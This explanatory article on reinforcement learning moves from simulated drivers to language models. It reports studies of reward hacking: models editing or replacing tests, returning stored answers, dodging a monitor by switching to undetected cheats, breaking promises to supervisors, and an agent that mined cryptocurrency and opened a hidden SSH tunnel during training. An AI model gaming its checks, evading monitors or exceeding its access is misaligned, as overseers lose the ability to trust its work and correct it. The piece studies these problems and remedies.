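Here q is the probability that the imitator gives an action, p is the probability that the policy gives it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the imitator would brake with probability 80 per cent and accelerate with probability 20 per cent. A policy that reverses those probabilities has a sum of 0.83, while one that brakes with probability 70 per cent has a sum of 0.03. The policy can still depart from the human habit if the points it gains outweigh the penalty.

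The researchers tested the policies among replayed human traffic.

| Human driving used | Collisions that were the policy's fault | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of recordings cut these collisions by two thirds, and more data made little further difference. A system that learned mainly by imitation, from 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of situations. However, the policies trained with human data left the road about twice as often as the one trained without it.

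The remaining collisions were also milder. The share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the level at which serious injuries become much more likely, fell from 23 per cent without human data to 2 per cent with it. The policies also took longer to finish an episode, averaging 64 steps instead of 38. That fits the earlier arithmetic, in which discounting makes it worth taking some risk to save a few seconds.

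On 200 especially difficult situations, the policies with human data still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of cases. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, because a replayed car follows its recorded path whatever happens and can cut straight into the policy's lane. For the same reason, replayed traffic cannot show how real drivers would respond to the policy, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well their results would apply on real roads.

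## The same training applied to language models

Developers train language models with the same cycle of attempts, scores and updates that produced the simulated drivers. The table shows how the terms apply to language models.

| Term | Simulated car | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The nearby road and traffic | The text so far, including the results of any commands |
| Action | Steering, accelerating or braking | The next token |
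| Episode | One trip | One answer, or a long computer task with dozens of commands |
| Environment | The streets and other road users | A set of problems with graders and, for computer tasks, a machine to work on |
| Reward | Points for waypoints, penalties for collisions | A score from tests, fixed rules or another model |

A language model has already learned from text, so its first attempts may include a trick that a random agent would need millions of episodes to find. A model working on a computer can also sometimes open or change the files that determine its score, whereas a simulated car cannot edit the code that counts its collisions.

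### Where the points come from

Developers can use tests to score programs and mathematics, and fixed rules to check a word limit or a format. They often use a second model to score qualities that no short program can measure, such as the clarity of an explanation.

These scores can override the wording of the question. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) wrote a sound reward and a flawed one for each of three tasks.

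| Task | Sound reward | Flawed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | 1 for staying within it | 1 for exceeding it |
| Divide 1 point between answers from Gemini and Claude that people liked equally | Highest for 0.5 each | Highest for 0.9 to Gemini and 0.1 to Claude |
| Write a program | 1 for passing all ten tests | 1 for passing some tests and failing others |

In the judging task, the reward is 1 minus half the total distance between the model's two scores and the target scores. An even split earns 1 under the sound reward and 1 − ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6 under the flawed one.

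Three models were trained on each task with group comparison, using eight attempts per question. The questions were the same under the flawed and sound rewards. With the flawed rewards, the models broke the word limit every time, favoured Gemini in at least 93 per cent of judgements, and wrote partly failing programs in 59 to 67 per cent of attempts. With the sound rewards, the figures were 0, 0 and 11 to 15 per cent. Under the flawed rewards, the models learned to ignore the instruction to keep answers short, which was still in every question, because long answers earned the points.

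### A program that always returns 0

Most flawed graders are less perverse than these. They give full reward for the intended behaviour, but also for something else.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a programming problem of this kind. Given a string of letters and a number k, the program has to count the unbroken stretches of the string in which some letter appears at least k times. One test is visible to the model, with the string "abcdefg" and k = 2. No letter appears twice, so the right answer is 0.

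| Program | Result for "abcdefg", k = 2 | Result for "abacb", k = 2 | Reward if only the visible test counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the stretches | 0 (right) | 4 (right) | 1 |
| Always returns 0 | 0 (right) | 0 (wrong) | 1 |

The second program earns full reward without doing the work, and it can even have a higher average score than honest programs. If the model tries each approach half the time, and its honest programs pass the test in 60 per cent of attempts because some contain mistakes, the overall average score is 0.8. Honest attempts then have an average advantage of −0.2 and the short cut has +0.2, so training makes the short cut more common.

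If the team added "abacb" to the visible tests, this program would fail, but the model could write another that recognises both strings and returns the stored answers. The team therefore has to score the program on inputs the model has not seen.

### Penalising only the cheating that a monitor detects

A team might also search for such tricks and take points away for them. Ward and colleagues tested this with a monitor (a program that looks for cheating) that could detect some tricks but not others.

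They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a number puzzle called Countdown. The model receives some numbers and a target, and has to reach the target using each number once. With 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, the answer is 44 + 19 + 35. The model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test, and gets full reward if its solution passes the test it returned. That leaves several ways to cheat:

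- It can replace the test with one that always passes.
- It can delete the check that each number appears exactly once. The bare number 98 would then pass as a solution.
- It can change the numbers or the target in the solution file and solve an easier puzzle.

The monitor detected every always-passing test but none of the other tricks. The model cheated in 4.7 per cent of attempts at the start, after a warm-up phase meant to make it try such tricks more consistently.

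Without a penalty, the model learned to use always-passing tests in most attempts. With a penalty for detected cheating, it stopped using them but deleted the check on the numbers in about 26 per cent of attempts. The monitor did not detect these deletions, so it would have shown cheating falling to zero. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, because the model was never penalised for deleting the check. Similarly, the cars in Tartu avoided the stop-line penalty by driving round the line.

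In a smaller experiment, a model earned 1 point for correctly answering questions such as what colour a banana is. The reward also included a deliberate mistake, giving 0.1 points for certain emphatic words. The monitor detected "actually" but not "indeed". The table compares the points for three attempts, using a hypothetical penalty of 0.5 points.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
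|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow | 1.0 | −0.07 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| A banana is actually yellow | 1.1 | +0.03 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| A banana is indeed yellow | 1.1 | +0.03 | 1.1 | +0.2 |

The penalty lowers the group's average, which raises the advantage of the other two answers, though the one with "indeed" still has the highest. Once the model stops saying "actually", the plain answer scores below the average again and training discourages it. In the experiment, the model ended up saying "indeed" consistently.

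### Storing the cheating separately

Ward and colleagues propose a remedy called GRAFT, which controls which part of the network learns from each attempt without changing the reward. They add two sets of new weights to the model, one to keep and one to discard.

1. The model attempts the task with both sets switched on.
2. If the monitor flags an attempt, the update changes only the set to discard. If not, it changes both.
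3. The model also practises on separate programming problems that offer no chance to cheat, with only the set to keep switched on.
4. After training, the team deletes the other set.

A flagged attempt still earns its full reward, so the model gains nothing by switching to a trick the monitor misses. The model used tests that always pass in up to 38 per cent of attempts before the deletion, but afterwards cheating of every kind fell to 1.6 per cent, less than at the start. In a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When the researchers ignored the monitor and let every attempt change both sets, cheating remained at about 22 per cent after the deletion.

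The undetected tricks hardly appeared during this training. Ward and colleagues suggest that once a model earns full reward from one trick, another adds little. Group comparison produces this effect directly, because attempts with equal scores lead to no update.

The researchers chose tasks in which penalties drive models toward undetected cheating, so the experiments do not measure how often this happens in practice. Their monitors were also simple programs, whereas developers may use language models. Ward and colleagues cite cases in which a model under training learned to cheat too subtly for a language-model monitor to notice, or tricked the monitor by impersonating it. Li and Shi avoided this problem by penalizing individual actions only for violations that a program could check reliably.

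GRAFT often leaves the model worse at the task than a penalty does, possibly because deleting the second set of weights also deletes useful skills. In one sorting task, the model cheated on every attempt, so there were no honest attempts to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better there because it made honest sorting worthwhile in more cases.

### Cheating that spreads to other tasks

Ward and colleagues then gave the Countdown-trained models a set of programming problems, including the one with the string of letters. Countdown offers no way to store the answers to visible tests, so the models had never earned points for that trick.

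| Training on Countdown | Programs with stored answers |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Ordinary reward | 31.2% |
| Penalty for detected cheating | 28.8% |
| Permission to cheat during training | 23.0% |
| GRAFT, after the deletion | 7.6% |

The models had learned something broader than the tricks that earned points in training, but how much of it carried over to a new task depended on how closely that task resembled the old one. The researchers tested the GRAFT model, before the deletion, on five altered layouts of the problems. In four of the five, it cheated about as often as an untrained model.

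Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, found a more serious case of the effects of training spreading beyond the original task. Its models learned to exploit flaws in the tests for coding tasks. Ward and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such training can also lead to deception and the sabotage of research.

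*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) attributes the spread to a conflict between what the developers want and what the grader rewards. A model that earns points for something its developers evidently do not want can learn to treat the grader's approval as an aim separate from doing the task.

In its study, Anthropic reduced the spread by removing some of that conflict through inoculation prompting. During training, developers tell the model that the cheat is allowed, so cheating doesn't go against its instructions. They remove this permission before releasing the model. Because each update mainly changes behaviour in situations similar to the one that produced it, the model should cheat less once the permission is gone.

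Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy, and point to later work in which misbehaviour could still return in particular contexts. In the Countdown experiments, permission to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it when every puzzle could be cheated on. When only half of them could, it worked as well as GRAFT.

Rewarding good behaviour in some situations can also improve a model's behaviour in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including tests outside the areas used in training, and the improvement persisted when people tried to undermine it. But a model that had learned to recognise what graders like would also do well on many such tests.

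### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

Computer tasks also differ from driving simulators in that the agent may be using real equipment while it is still learning. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* describes a 2026 case in which a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME. During training, the agent tried to mine cryptocurrency, that is, to use computing power to earn digital money. It also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a hidden connection from inside the system to an outside computer. Its instructions had not mentioned mining or tunnels.

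The company's security alarms exposed the behaviour. The team then placed tighter restrictions on the model and changed its training to prevent unsafe actions. Axios gives no further details of the new training.

The right change would depend on whether mining helped the agent earn reward. If the grader gave higher scores to attempts that included mining, the team would have to find out why. If mining had no effect on the score, training could still have reinforced it by coincidence, because training can reinforce every command in a successful attempt.

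Blocking outside connections would help in either case, but it would not stop mining on the machine itself. ROME's reward might have looked normal throughout, so a team also has to monitor network traffic and processor use.

### Does a model come to seek reward?

The examples so far describe what models do. They leave open whether a model that earns high reward is trying to earn it.

Alexander Turner's 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* argued against assuming that trained agents pursue reward. Reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that computation need not refer to reward. Betley's *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) repeats an example credited to Turner, in which a robot that collects rubbish might develop the rule "if the rubbish detector is active near the centre of view, grab". This rule earns points, but the robot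 would still follow it if the points stopped.

High reward is not evidence that an agent wants reward. In CoinRun, for example, an agent earned its points in training by running to the right, and it kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. Some agents may still learn to aim at reward.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, a kind of behaviour, from reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what would score well and acting on it. A model can do either without the other.

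| | Earns reward in an unintended way | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about reward | Sees that stored answers would pass the tests, decides that this scores higher and does it | Sees the same chance, expects a grader to catch it and writes a proper program |
| Does not reason about reward | The boat circling in CoastRunners | Solves the problem without considering the score |

The two models in the right-hand column produce the same program. The difference appears only if the first comes to expect that nobody will check.

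One way to tell them apart is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, the reasoning mostly suggested that the models were not thinking about reward. Some models reasoned about how to stay within a length limit, then wrote answers three times that long. A second model that read the reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of the reward hacking. This fits Turner's view that training can reinforce a behaviour directly.

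However, written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the question nor the written reasoning mentioned one.

### Swapping what the grader likes

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore measured reward-seeking by changing what a model had learned about its grader and watching whether its behaviour changed. They used harmless choices of programming style. For example, a program can build a list with a loop or with a shorter form called a comprehension. The test works as follows:

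1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents. They train another on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies write programs, and the researchers count the comprehensions.

The gap is the share of the first copy's programs that use comprehensions minus the same share for the second copy. If the first copy uses them in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero.

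The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's. In earlier trials they described only one preference, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that the documents attributed to European law, because it reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law. The researchers also did not state the preferences in the question, because a capable model may then recognise it as a test.

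They first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. But the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned toward the grader before this training.

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Three choices of style, six pairs of authorities and two directions required 36 separately trained copies of each version. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest version to the latest. The gaps between users, the leadership and European law changed much less, whereas a general increase in obedience to whatever the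 documents described would have raised those too.

Another test concerned honesty rather than style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, even though using it was the way to complete the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards completing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
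|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. Changing the documents roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report, produced the same pattern.

Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, a safety research group, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. It was 15 points in the one based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned more than how to edit them.

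These results show that what a model has learned about its grader can change its behaviour, and that this influence grew during one training run. This is compatible with Turner's argument, because reasoning about the grader is a computation inside the model, and training will strengthen it if it leads to high scores. The test does not show whether the model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights.

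The increase may also not be universal. It was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others, and most of the tasks were short. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training did not produce reward-seeking, or perhaps the documents did not work well on this model. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times, and warn that this makes a negative result on a new model hard to interpret.

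### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because working out what the grader rewards can help in nearly every environment, while a habit such as returning a stored answer helps only in some. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. Such measurements would give researchers a shared way to test such arguments.

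A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model begins each task either with a habit suited to that environment or by working out what the grader wants, and the habit is at first 1,000 times as likely. Training lasts 100 rounds, divided equally among the environments. Each round in which an approach scores well multiplies its weight by 1.1. A habit gains weight only in rounds from its own environment, while working out what the grader wants gains weight in all 100.

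| Environments | Rounds in each | Final weight of each habit | Final weight of reward-seeking | Share of attempts that seek reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13,780,600 | 13,781 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 117,391 | 13,781 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 6,727 | 13,781 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 2,594 | 13,781 | 84% |

With one environment, both approaches grow equally and the habit keeps its lead. With ten, each habit gets too little practice to stay ahead.

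The toy model in *Physics of RL* is more carefully built and gives a similar result. More varied training can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between where reward-seeking wins and where it loses is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so if reward-seeking starts out ten times as rare, the training needs to be more varied by a roughly fixed factor for it to win. Such models show how training could produce reward-seeking and give researchers something to test, but they do not show that any particular language model has become a reward-seeker.

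The example also leaves out a strong competitor to reward-seeking, which is doing what the user asked. This strategy also works in every environment if the graders are sound. Suppose it starts out 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking. With ten environments and sound graders, both strategies are rewarded in all 100 rounds and the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1. If one grader rewards the wrong behaviour, doing what the user asked goes unrewarded in ten rounds and the ratio falls to 386 to 1. With these numbers, reward-seeking becomes the more likely strategy only if at least eight of the ten graders are flawed.

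The outcome therefore depends on how often the graders disagree with the user and how likely each strategy was at the start. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes such models as far from certain to arise, partly because inoculation prompting can let a well-intentioned model score almost as well as one that seeks reward. It also lists reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour in this way.

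Fixing flawed graders removes the advantage that reward-seeking has over doing as asked, but not the reward-seeking that has already developed. Under a sound grader, a model that seeks reward does what the user wants and earns full marks, so training puts no pressure on it to change.
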